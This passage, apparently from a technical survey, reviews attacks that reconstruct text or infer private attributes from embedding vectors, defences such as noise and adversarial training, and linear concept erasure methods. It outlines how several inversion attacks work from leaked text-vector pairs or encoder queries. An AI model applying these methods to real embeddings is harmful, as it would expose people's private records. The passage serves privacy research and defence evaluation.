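Vec2Text needs millions of matched pairs of text and vector, plus continued access to the encoder. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, considered an attacker who cannot query the encoder. This attacker trains a surrogate model that imitates the encoder, then develops the attack on the surrogate. In tests on several encoders and a clinical dataset, the method inferred sensitive information much better than earlier attacks did under the same restriction.

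The surrogate still requires leaked pairs of text and vector, about 8,000 of them according to Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*. Their own attack uses 1,000 or fewer. The attacker first trains a text generator on vectors from their own encoder, using 150,000 public texts. The leaked pairs then serve only to translate the victim's vectors into the attacker's. If e_V is the victim encoder's vector for a leaked text and e_A is the attacker's vector for the same text, the attacker chooses the matrix W that minimises

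Σ ‖e_A − e_V W‖²

over the leaked pairs. This is ordinary linear regression and takes a single calculation. To read a stolen vector, the attacker multiplies it by W and gives the result to the generator.

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored 38 to 46 on ROUGE-L across six encoders, including two from OpenAI. ROUGE-L rates the overlap between two texts from 0 to 100, based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. The generator scored only 54 on the attacker's own vectors, so a better generator would probably raise all these scores.

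Chen and colleagues also overstate the result with a single leaked pair, which they describe as enough for a partly successful attack. The score with one pair was about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors. With only one pair, the regression turns every stolen vector into a multiple of the same vector, which gives the generator almost no information about the original text. With 30 pairs the score passed 20, which is better evidence of a real leak.

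Two later attacks need no leaked pairs but must query the encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) uses a language model to propose the next word of a text and keeps the 30 partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. It then prompts the model for similar sentences and repeats the search. A correction model combines the results. This model is trained once, on 400 documents, and works for encoders that were not used in its training. The rebuilt texts had word-overlap scores (F1) of 50 to 60 out of 100 in tests on 32-token web passages with four open encoders.

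They also rebuilt emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, and GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions leaked information about the original. The criterion was whether a reconstruction revealed *any* information, so a vague hint about the topic would count. A more useful test would check for particular names, sums or decisions.

The attack needs no training, but it can require many encoder queries. At each step, it embeds up to 30 continuations of each of 30 partial texts. Over 32 tokens, that is as many as 28,800 queries, or about 260,000 for the nine rounds used on web passages. An attacker who wants to reconstruct more than about 20 texts from one encoder might need fewer queries by collecting Vec2Text's 5 million training pairs once.

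Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, reduced the number of queries to an average of 2,180 per text. Their attack also builds texts word by word, but it sends only the most promising candidates to the victim's encoder. It uses the returned embeddings to fit a linear map, much like ALGEN's, between the attacker's own encoder and the victim's. It then estimates from this map how the other candidates would score, and refits the map as the text grows.

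Zero2Text scored 17 to 26 on ROUGE-L across four encoders, two of them OpenAI's, on texts of up to 32 tokens. Scores in that range usually mean that the attack recovered the subject and some names. From a passage about BACnet, a protocol for controlling building equipment, it produced a sentence that named BACnet and explained its purpose in different words. ALGEN scored 14 to 16 in the same comparison, far below its own paper's results, because its leaked pairs came from a different kind of text. Vec2Text scored 8 to 9, but Kim and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 pairs instead of the millions it was designed for. An attacker with few resources should therefore expect to recover the gist, while one who can collect millions of pairs may recover the exact wording of short texts.

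Every reconstruction attack compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) requires either access to the encoder or a set of leaked pairs of inputs and their embeddings. A custodian can keep the encoder private, but leaked pairs are harder to prevent in a shared medical project, because each hospital can match its own patients' records to the released vectors.

### Defences and the attackers they faced

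The simplest defence is to add random noise to every number in the vector. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced search quality by about 2% and cut Vec2Text's reconstruction score to 13% of its original level. At 0.1, search stopped working almost entirely. A GTR-base vector has 768 numbers and a length of one, so noise of 0.01 per number adds an error of length about 0.28. Noise of 0.1 adds an error of length about 2.8, nearly three times the length of the vector itself.

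The seemingly good tradeoff at a noise level of 0.01 comes from a test against an attacker who had trained only on clean vectors and made no allowance for the noise. Zhang and colleagues report that their attack remains effective at the same noise level.

Kim and colleagues tested noise designed for local differential privacy, a formal guarantee covered later. On OpenAI embeddings of biomedical text, the strongest setting cut Zero2Text's ROUGE-L from 26 to just under 14. A setting with a quarter of that protection cut it only to 23. They did not measure how much the noise harmed search or classification, so we cannot tell from their test whether embeddings protected at the strongest setting remain useful for those tasks.

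Liu, Yao and colleagues, in *Eguard*, found that two defences based on differential privacy lowered the accuracy of sentiment classification on one encoder's embeddings from 94.3% to 60.7% and 54.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Their own defence, Eguard, left it at 93.8%.

Eguard passes each finished embedding through a 24-layer projection network, which outputs a new vector for release. Training minimises

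task error + α × I(text; released vector) + β × I(keywords; antonyms)

where I is an estimate of mutual information, and α and β set the weight of each goal. The middle term penalises vectors that reveal the text. The last one is meant to keep opposites such as "hot" and "cold" apart, so that the vectors stay useful. The projection network made each training batch roughly two to three times slower in most tests.

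Liu and colleagues' attacker recovered most of the words from undefended embeddings, with F1 scores usually above 90. Eguard reduced the scores to about 4 to 5, and they stayed there when the researchers replaced the attacker's GPT-2 text generator with larger models. This is the best trade-off among the defences here, but there are three reasons for caution.

The main tests used attackers that generate a text directly from the vector. They did not include attacks that guess, compare and correct, which make the strongest use of access to an encoder. The scores of 4 or 5 are also surprisingly low. A text generator trained on the protected vectors should get common words right even if the vectors contained no information about the text, and random vectors produced a word overlap of 8 in Chen and colleagues' tests. The attackers may therefore not have fully adapted to the defence. The estimate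 of mutual information comes from a trained network, and a stronger network might find more, as with a probe's score.

Eguard also needs a task to train on. It performed fairly well on some datasets outside its training data, but protection and accuracy both dropped when Liu and colleagues applied it to a different encoder. A custodian who doesn't know how the embeddings will be used cannot assume that the reported accuracy will apply.

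*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) mentions another approach, multiplying the vectors by a secret number. If only a single number is used, an attacker can cancel it by rescaling every vector to length one. Chen and colleagues tested several published defences against ALGEN and found none effective.

A defence's designers choose the attacks they test it against, so they can miss weaknesses. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) gives an example from a related field, the reconstruction of training images from a classifier. The designers of one defence had tested it against attackers who changed their loss function and attackers who changed their learning rate, but not against attackers who changed both, and the combination exposed a weakness. For face embeddings, *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*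 reports that attackers could still re-identify at least 30% of users of defended systems that kept an accuracy of 80% or more.

### Recognising a known person

In identity linkage, an attacker matches an unlabelled embedding to a person using a reference set of embeddings from known people. The attacker may not need to reconstruct the original data. A simple method averages each person's embeddings in the reference set and assigns the unlabelled embedding to the person with the nearest average.

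In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) measured linkage as part of an audit that ran several tests on the same embeddings. The data were electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. Three frozen encoders, BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT, turned short stretches of recording into embeddings. The main dataset covered 20 people, and Tai repeated parts of the audit on three other datasets.

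With all 20 people in the reference set, the nearest-average method identified the right person 95% of the time from BIOT embeddings, 76% from LaBraM and 47% from EEGPT. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. On a dataset of 13 sleepers, LaBraM's rate was 20%, compared with 8% for guessing.

These figures apply to a company or hospital that already holds embeddings of the people it wants to recognise, so they don't show that anyone could name a stranger from an EEG embedding. The reference and test samples came from the same recording run, so some matches may reflect how the electrodes were positioned that day. A custodian worried that people could be tracked over time would need a test with recordings from different days.

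### Four tests on the same EEG embeddings

Tai's audit tested identity linkage, reconstruction, membership and attributes. The attributes were spectral features, which describe how strong the signal is at each frequency. A decoder predicted these features from the embedding, and Tai measured how closely the predictions correlated with the true values.

To check that the correlation came from the embeddings, Tai trained the same kind of decoder on two controls. One replaced the embeddings with random numbers. The other used real embeddings but shuffled them, so that each went with the wrong stretch of recording. The reported gain is

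gain = correlation with real embeddings − the higher of the two control correlations

If a decoder scores 0.42 on real embeddings, 0.01 on random numbers and 0.02 on shuffled embeddings, the gain is 0.40. A decoder that had learned only the average spectrum of an EEG would score equally well on all three, so its gain would be zero.

Tai also split the data by person, training on 13 people and testing on the other seven. The gains for new people were lower but still clear:

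| Encoder | Identity linkage, 20 known people | Membership AUROC | Attribute gain, same people | Attribute gain, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT | 95% | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| LaBraM | 76% | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EEGPT | 47% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Here the model was a small classifier trained on the embeddings, not the encoder itself.

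Tai is only partly right to argue that an auditor who relied on reconstruction, membership or identity tests alone would have cleared embeddings that leak spectral features. The reconstruction test looked for near-duplicates among neighbouring stretches of the raw recordings and found none. This helps rule out copying as an explanation for the attribute results, but nobody tried to rebuild a recording from its embedding, so the test could not have shown that the release was safe from reconstruction.

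The identity test also gives a pass only because of how it is set up. When the test people are absent from the reference set, they can't be matched to anyone, so Tai records the identity risk as zero. An auditor who saw the 95% linkage rate for known people would have had good reason to stop the release. The membership test is the best example of a misleading pass, because its AUROC for BIOT was close to chance even though the spectral features were easy to recover. However, the membership AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.70 across the eight settings Tai tested, and a cautious auditor might not accept the higher values.

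The disagreement is clearer when Tai adds noise. At the highest noise level, linkage from BIOT embeddings fell from 92% to 26%, while the attribute gain fell from 0.84 to 0.35. An audit that measured only identity linkage would overstate how much protection the noise gave.

Tai turns the disagreement into a score by subtracting the larger of the membership and identity risks from the attribute gain. A positive score means "block". With BIOT's membership risk set at 0.085, the score is 0.399 − 0.085 = 0.314. This is a poor rule for deciding on a release because it subtracts an AUROC from a correlation, and because the score falls when membership leakage rises. Embeddings with an attribute gain of 0.4 and a membership risk of 0.45 would score −0.05, even though they leak more than BIOT's. A custodian would do better to set a limit for each risk and require the embeddings to meet all of them.

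### A decoder that transfers between encoders

Tai regards another experiment as the decisive evidence. An attacker trains a decoder for spectral features on one encoder's embeddings, say BIOT's. Using recordings of the 13 training people, the attacker then fits a linear map from LaBraM's embeddings to BIOT's. The attacker can then apply the map to a new person's LaBraM embedding and run the BIOT decoder on the result. The attack worked in all six directions between the three encoders. The average gains over the controls ranged from 0.24 to 0.44, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was at least 0.081 in every direction.

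An existing decoder could therefore still be useful after a switch to a new encoder. But fitting the map requires both encoders' vectors for the same recordings. Someone who can produce those usually has the recordings, and could compute the spectral features and train a decoder on the new embeddings directly. Direct decoders did about as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the encoders organise this information similarly than that there is a new danger.

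A theorem in the paper offers an explanation. In the simplest case, the gain is at least √β − ρ₀, where β is the overlap between the parts of the attribute that the two encoders expose and ρ₀ is the highest control correlation. Rearranging this inequality shows that (gain + ρ₀)² is the maximum overlap, not the minimum that Tai infers from the measured gains. Those gains therefore do not establish that the overlap is large.

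Each confidence interval comes from five random, largely overlapping splits of the same 20 people. The intervals measure how much the result depends on the split, and Tai presents them as a check on stability, not as a guarantee that the results hold for other people or devices.

### Whether the leaked features are sensitive

Developers build EEG encoders to keep spectral features because tasks such as sleep staging depend on them. Finding these features in the embeddings is therefore closer to confirming that the encoders work than to discovering a secret. Tai reports that a linear classifier predicted which of five sleep stages a new person was in with a balanced accuracy of 51%, compared with 20% for always guessing the same stage. This prediction is the permitted task for a sleep clinic, but it might be a disclosure if a company released the embeddings to help people control a computer.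 The audit did not test whether the embeddings reveal a diagnosis, which more patients would want to keep private.

This ambiguity also affects Tai's conclusion that no tested defence gave useful protection. In one set of tests, the decoder distinguished sleep from waking with a balanced accuracy of 91% without noise and 80% with heavy noise, or 82% when the attacker knew the noise level and gave less weight to the numbers the noise had damaged most. In Tai's tests of differentially private training, telling sleep from waking was both the useful task and the leak, so no defence could have reduced one and preserved the other. A fair test needs a sensitive attribute that differs from the permitted task.

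## Training experiments that hide an attribute from an adversary

When the sensitive attribute differs from the permitted task, a custodian can try to train an encoder that keeps the information needed for the task and hides the attribute. Adversarial debiasing, which Song and Shmatikov briefly tested, does this by training the encoder against a second network, the adversary, that tries to predict the attribute from the embeddings. By the end of training, the adversary often does no better than guessing. But researchers who then trained a new classifier on the same embeddings have often recovered the attribute.

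### The two-player game

The method uses three networks. The encoder produces the embedding, a task classifier uses it to predict the permitted label W, and the adversary uses it to predict the sensitive attribute Z. Training adjusts the encoder and the task classifier to minimise

task loss − λ × adversary's loss

and adjusts the adversary to minimise the adversary's loss. Accurate predictions have a low loss, so the minus sign rewards the encoder when the adversary makes mistakes. The weight λ sets how much hiding Z matters compared with predicting W. Without the task loss, the encoder could win by giving every record the same embedding, which would hide Z but be useless.

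Each training step has four parts:

1. The encoder turns a batch of records into embeddings, and the other two networks make their predictions.
2. The adversary's weights change to make its predictions of Z more accurate.
3. The task classifier's weights change to make its predictions of W more accurate.
4. The encoder's weights change to help the task classifier and hinder the adversary.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a convenient way to train the encoder and adversary together in one pass. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased, and training moves each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary passes embeddings forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradients that come back by −λ.

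Suppose increasing one of the encoder's weights would lower both losses, with a gradient of −0.5 for the task and −0.8 for the adversary. If λ is 1, the encoder's combined gradient is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so training lowers the weight, which hides Z but raises the task loss. If λ is 0.5, the combined gradient is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so training raises the weight.

### Early uses and a conditional guarantee

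In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) wanted a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as film reviews, to work on another, such as book reviews. Their adversary predicted which kind of data each embedding came from. Because they weren't protecting a secret, leftover traces of the source didn't matter as long as the classifier was accurate on the new data.

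Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the idea to fairness and private information, where leftover traces matter much more. They proposed that one party could make the embeddings fair for others to reuse. Ideally, the adversary would reach its best performance after every change to the encoder, but they considered this unrealistic and alternated single steps instead. An adversary that is too good gives the encoder weak gradients, so they sometimes stopped updating the adversary once its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90%. That can help training, but it makes the adversary a poor test of whether the embeddings still contain the attribute.

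Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, showed what a perfect adversary would guarantee. Suppose a recipient's classifier gives a positive answer to 60% of older patients and 40% of younger ones, a demographic parity gap of 20 points. Anyone could use the same classifier to guess age, answering "older" whenever it says yes, and would be right for 60% of each group. The best possible adversary does at least this well, so for every recipient's classifier

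gap ≤ 2 × (best adversary's balanced accuracy) − 1

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) point out in *FARE* that a trained network only approximates the best possible adversary, with no guarantee of how closely, so its score cannot certify a limit on the gap. For example, if the training adversary scores 0.5 but the best possible one would score 0.7, the true limit is 40 points, although the training adversary's score implies a limit of zero.

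Madras and colleagues also tested reuse by training an encoder on health insurance records to hide whether patients were over 70. They then froze it and trained ordinary classifiers on its embeddings to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. The difference in error rates between age groups was on average about 20% smaller than with classifiers trained directly on the records. A separate network could still predict the age group from the embeddings with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% when the encoder was trained without protection and about 74% for always guessing the more common group. The method removed roughly half of the network's advantage over that guess.

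To keep the embeddings useful for new tasks, Madras and colleagues had to add a training term that rewards the encoder when a decoder can rebuild the original record. They explain that without this term, training would remove everything irrelevant to the original label. A custodian who doesn't know the future tasks faces the same problem. But the added term also preserves details that may correlate with Z.

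### Testing with a fresh attacker

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an adversary's failure to predict an attribute means the attribute is gone. One of their datasets, DIAL, contains tweets that software labelled with the author's race (Black or white). The other, PAN16, contains tweets from 436 users whose gender and age group (18 to 34, or 35 and over) annotators determined from their profiles. Elazar and Goldberg used about 160,000 tweets from each dataset for training and 10,000 for testing.

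The encoder had to predict either a tweet's sentiment, labeled using emojis that were then removed from the text, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The data was balanced so that guessing would be right 50% of the time and the task label would reveal nothing about the attribute.

For race and sentiment, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the training data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time. On a further set of 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, an attacker reached 59.7%. The other combinations gave similar results, with the adversary always near 50%:

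| Encoder's task | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training reduced every leak, but for gender and age most of the leak remained.

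The next experiments used stronger adversaries. The original adversary had a hidden layer of 300 units, and none of the five larger versions, which had up to 8,000 units, hid race better on the sentiment task. For age, an adversary with 500 units cut the attacker's accuracy to 54.3%, but one with 5,000 units left it at 60.2%, slightly higher than with no adversary. Raising the weight λ to 5 stopped the encoder from learning sentiment. On the mention task, the same weight reduced the age attacker's accuracy to 53.2% but also lowered task accuracy to 69.0%.

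Training against five adversaries lowered the race attacker's accuracy to 54.8% on the sentiment task and the gender attacker's to 54.1%. With ten adversaries, the encoder couldn't learn its task. Combining these changes gave no further improvement. The lowest figures also slightly understate what an attacker can recover, because each is the best result from about 14 configurations scored on the same test tweets.

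Sensitive attributes usually correlate with the task label in real data, and this made them harder to hide. When Elazar and Goldberg trained the encoder on tweets in which race and sentiment were correlated, the attacker still predicted race with 60.6% accuracy after training with one adversary and 58.6% with five. With larger adversaries, its accuracy was between 63.8% and 69.4%. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, so it could not have reached these accuracies by predicting sentiment.

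### Why the adversary's failure is weak evidence

An adversary can fail because it is too weak. Against a linear adversary, for instance, the encoder can move information about smoking into whether two numbers agree, which no linear classifier can detect, as in the earlier example. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns of this and suggests training against increasingly strong adversaries. But limited capacity cannot fully explain Elazar and Goldberg's result, because their attacker had the same architecture as their adversary.

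The attacker also had the advantage that the encoder had stopped changing. Suppose an embedding contains a number that is 1 for smokers and −1 for everyone else. The adversary learns that positive means smoker, and the encoder then swaps the signs, which makes this rule wrong for everyone. Once the adversary has learned the new rule, the encoder swaps them back. Over many rounds, the adversary's accuracy might average 50%. But whenever training stops, a new probe can learn the current rule and identify every smoker.

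The encoder's gradients depend on the adversary's current weights, so training favours whatever change most disrupts the predictions made with those weights, whether or not that change removes the information.

If the encoder raises the adversary's loss without removing information about the attribute, the lower limit on leakage described in the section on probing becomes misleading. For an evenly split attribute, the loss might rise from 0.4 bits to 1 bit, which lowers the limit from 0.6 bits to zero even though the embeddings leak as much as before.

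Elazar and Goldberg also found that the encoder had not hidden the attribute even in the tweets it was trained on. Attackers trained on 90% of those tweets and tested on the other 10% were right 58.1% to 64.3% of the time. Tweets that nearly all attackers classified correctly tended to contain rarer words, perhaps because such words appear too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide what they reveal.

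### What adversarial training can offer

The method still has advantages. It can train the whole encoder for the permitted task, so the encoder can learn features that help predict W but reveal little about Z. It can also target nonlinear traces of Z, since both the encoder and the adversary can be nonlinear. It reduced leakage in all four of Elazar and Goldberg's comparisons, usually lowering task accuracy by two or three points.

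Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, proposed replacing the adversary with an upper limit on leakage. If X is the original record and E its embedding, then

I(E; Z) ≤ I(E; X) − H(X | Z) + decoder's loss

Here a decoder rebuilds the record from the embedding and the true value of Z. Training penalises the total information the embedding holds about the record, I(E; X), and the decoder's reconstruction errors. Because the decoder receives Z separately, storing Z in the embedding doesn't reduce the penalty. The remaining term, H(X | Z), is the uncertainty about the record once Z is known. It depends only on the data, so training doesn't need it, but the custodian can't calculate the limit without it. This method therefore doesn't produce a certificate either.

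Moyer and colleagues compared the approaches on US census records, with gender as the sensitive attribute. When they tried to reproduce an earlier adversarial method, its adversary failed during training, but a new one easily predicted gender. The new adversary was 88.8% accurate on that method's embeddings and 77.6% accurate on embeddings from their own method, compared with 67.5% for always giving the more common answer. Their method leaked much less about gender, but the remaining leak was still large. Both sets of embeddings predicted the permitted label about equally well. Moyer and colleagues accept that an adversary may be easier to use in some settings, and that a perfect one would do as well as their method.

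### Tests on foundation-model embeddings

Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, used gradient reversal to hide the hospital signature in tissue images. Zhang left the encoders frozen and trained a small network, called an adaptor, to transform their embeddings. For the UNI2-H encoder, the AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.96 to 0.51, while accuracy at distinguishing two types of breast cancer stayed at 92%. For Phikon-v2, the hospital AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.76.

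These results don't show that the hospital signature is gone, because Zhang describes no attacker trained afterwards on the converted embeddings. For two encoders, the hospital classifier was right only 18% or 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four hospitals. A training adversary would be expected to score this low if the adaptor had learned to mislead it.

In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran a much more demanding test on face recognition systems, which store an embedding for each enrolled person and compare it with the embedding of a new photograph. TEMPER learns a linear map that shortens each 512-number embedding and is trained to make an adversary's predictions of gender or ethnicity as uncertain as possible. The adversary also trains on embeddings saved from earlier steps, to discourage the sign-swapping problem. Another term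 in the training objective keeps the embeddings of different photographs of the same person similar.

With the map held fixed, Öztürk and colleagues trained four kinds of attacker on the shortened embeddings, tested them on other people, and reported the best score. Balanced accuracy in predicting gender fell from 96.0% to at most 52.5%. But with the system set to falsely match one in 1,000 pairs of different people, the share of genuine matches it recognised fell from 97.6% to 82.4%, so false rejections rose about sevenfold.

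Much of this protection came from shortening the embeddings. Öztürk and colleagues also tested simple shortening, which keeps only the 22 main directions of variation and uses no gender labels. With this method, 82.3% of genuine matches were recognised and attackers scored 58.4%. The adversary helped more at a milder setting, where about 92% of genuine matches were recognised and attackers scored 54.5% against TEMPER and 70.7% against simple shortening. Two earlier adversarial methods, PASS and SensitiveNets, did worse than simple shortening, and the best attacker stayed above 70% at every setting tested. Without this comparison, an auditor could attribute to the adversary protection that came from shortening the embeddings.

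One variant of TEMPER confirmed that a training adversary's score can be misleading. The adversary received a noisy copy of the embedding and scored at most 51.8%, but new attackers scored at least 62.2% on the noise-free version that the system would store.

The attackers' training data also mattered. The main attackers were trained on a different photograph collection from the one used for testing. When Öztürk and colleagues instead trained attackers on half the people in the test collection and tested them on the other half, the attackers' score for ethnicity at one setting rose from 36.2% to 53.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. At the two most protective settings, attackers still scored 28.7% and 30.0%. In a medical release, a participating hospital has labelled embeddings from the release itself, so an audit should give its attackers the same kind of data.

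*FairNVT* (2026) adds random noise inside an image encoder to hide an attribute. Attackers with ten hidden layers were only about 1% more accurate than those with three, but averaging several noisy versions of the same embedding made the attribute easier to recover. A custodian who relies on noise should therefore avoid releasing the same record repeatedly with fresh noise each time.

If a face-recognition embedding identifies a person, no training method can hide that person's gender from an attacker who already has it on record. Öztürk and colleagues therefore claim protection only for people whose labelled embeddings the attacker doesn't hold.

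### What the custodian must be able to train

A custodian needs the encoder's weights, suitable data and enough computing power to train the encoder itself. A hospital that gets embeddings from a commercial service usually has no access to the weights. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) lists Adversarial Scrubbing, a common benchmark baseline, among the methods that require retraining the model. Even organisations that own their encoder may not want to change it. Öztürk and colleagues note that operators rarely retrain a face-recognition network already in use, because they would have to enrol everyone again.

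An added layer such as Zhang's adaptor works on finished embeddings, so it suits the custodian that He and colleagues describe, who takes embeddings from a public model and protects them afterwards. The custodian still needs records labelled with Z, and the layer learns to hide only the labelled attributes. If somebody later identifies another sensitive attribute, the custodian has to train a new layer and release the embeddings again, and any recipient who kept the old version can still attack it.

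## Linear erasure of an attribute from finished embeddings

The main concept erasure methods apply one simple, fixed transformation to every finished embedding, so a custodian can use them without retraining the encoder or even having access to it. They take almost no computing power. One of them, LEACE, has a proof that it works, but the proof's scope is narrow and easy to overestimate.

### Removing a gender direction from words

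The first methods targeted word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of its context. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-number vectors trained on Google News articles. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction. "Nurse" and "receptionist" lay towards the "she" end of it, and "captain" and "architect" towards the "he" end. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed this pattern in three steps:

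1. They calculated the differences within ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and found the one direction that accounted for most of the variation in them.
2. For each word that does not refer to gender by definition, they subtracted the part of its vector that lay along this direction, then rescaled the vector to length one.
3. They adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both.

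They then used the vectors to generate analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y". Most crowd workers saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the top 150 analogies before the change and in 6% afterwards. The changed vectors did about as well as the originals on standard tests of word similarity.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender pattern remained in the altered vectors. They took the 5,000 words that were originally furthest towards either end of the gender direction. A nonlinear classifier trained on the altered vectors of 1,000 of these words predicted which end the other 4,000 came from with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for the original vectors. When they sorted the altered vectors of the 1,000 most extreme words into two clusters without labels, the clusters matched gender for 92.5% of the words.

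Removing one direction out of 300 barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". In effect, the classifier used the remaining information to reconstruct the number that Bolukbasi and colleagues had deleted. Gonen and Goldberg tested only words with extreme gender bias, so the accuracy would probably be lower for typical words.

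### Removing one classifier after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let labelled data determine which directions to remove. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the embeddings.
2. Treat the classifier's weights as a direction, and subtract the part of every embedding that lies along it. The classifier now gives everyone the same score.
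3. Train a new classifier on the changed embeddings, and stop when it does no better than the majority-class rate.

The nullspace in INLP's name is the set of vectors for which the classifier's weighted sum is zero. A linear classifier could still predict a word's gender association with 80.7% accuracy after the removal of ten directions based on hand-picked word pairs, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions.

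After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network was still 85.0% accurate. A different nonlinear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg used, did no better than chance, so an auditor who had tried only that one would have missed the leak.

INLP can also remove a lot of useful information, because each round deletes a direction from the embeddings. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds to hide gender in BERT embeddings of short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

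### Searching for the best direction to delete

INLP finds the best classifier and deletes its direction. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched instead for the deletion that hurts every linear classifier most. Their method, R-LACE, is a game like adversarial debiasing, except that the encoder stays frozen and the only permitted move against the classifier is to delete a fixed number of directions. If θ holds the classifier's weights and P is the matrix that deletes the directions, the game is

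min over θ, max over P, of the total loss when θ predicts Z from P × embedding

The search alternates between changing θ to lower the loss and changing P to raise it. This is awkward because an average of two deletion matrices is usually not a deletion matrix. R-LACE relaxes the restriction by allowing such averages during the search, and the R stands for this relaxation.

On BERT embeddings of biographies, R-LACE needed one direction where INLP needed about 100:

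| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy, linear attacker | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. In a separate test on word embeddings, two kinds of nonlinear classifier still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy after R-LACE was applied.

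The 2022 experiments also tested adversarial debiasing with gradient reversal. The accuracy of the adversaries used in training ended up close to chance, but new classifiers predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy, a much larger failure than those Elazar and Goldberg found.

### Why equal averages block linear predictors

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search with a formula. The formula relies on a theorem that embeddings are linearly guarded if and only if every group has the same average embedding.

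The theorem assumes that the prediction loss is convex, meaning that the loss for an average score is never higher than the average of the losses for the individual scores. Squared error is convex, and so is log loss, which probes are usually trained to minimise.

If smokers and non-smokers have the same average embedding, a constant guess predicts smoking status at least as well as any linear predictor under a convex loss. A linear predictor's average score for a group is its score for the group's average embedding, so both groups have the same average score. Replacing each person's score with that average gives a constant guess and, by convexity, cannot raise the average loss in either group.

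Conversely, suppose the averages differ by a vector δ, and a share p of the people smoke. The best constant guess gives everyone a probability p of smoking. Add a small weight t in the direction of δ, so that people whose embeddings lie further towards the smokers' average get higher scores. The log loss initially changes at a rate of

−p(1 − p)‖δ‖²

per unit of t. This is negative unless δ is zero, so if the averages differ at all, some linear predictor beats the constant guess.

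The covariance c between the embedding and Z equals p(1 − p)δ, so it is zero exactly when the averages are equal. Multiplying every embedding by a matrix also multiplies c by that matrix, so the embeddings become linearly guarded exactly when the matrix maps c to zero.

### The LEACE formula

Many matrices turn c into zero, including one that turns every embedding into zero and makes it useless. LEACE uses the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. If μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, the new version of an embedding e is

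r(e) = e − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (e − μ)

The formula subtracts the average from the embedding and multiplies the result by Σ^(−1/2). This whitens the embedding, making its numbers uncorrelated and giving each a variance of one. The matrix P then projects the whitened embedding onto the direction in which the whitened group averages differ, which isolates the part to remove. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original embedding.

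Whitening helps because it accounts for correlations between the numbers. In an example from the paper, the first number is randomly 1 or −1 and is independent of Z, which is also 1 or −1. The second number is the first plus Z. Setting the second number to zero hides Z, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second number with a copy of the first, which removes only Z and halves the change to 1.

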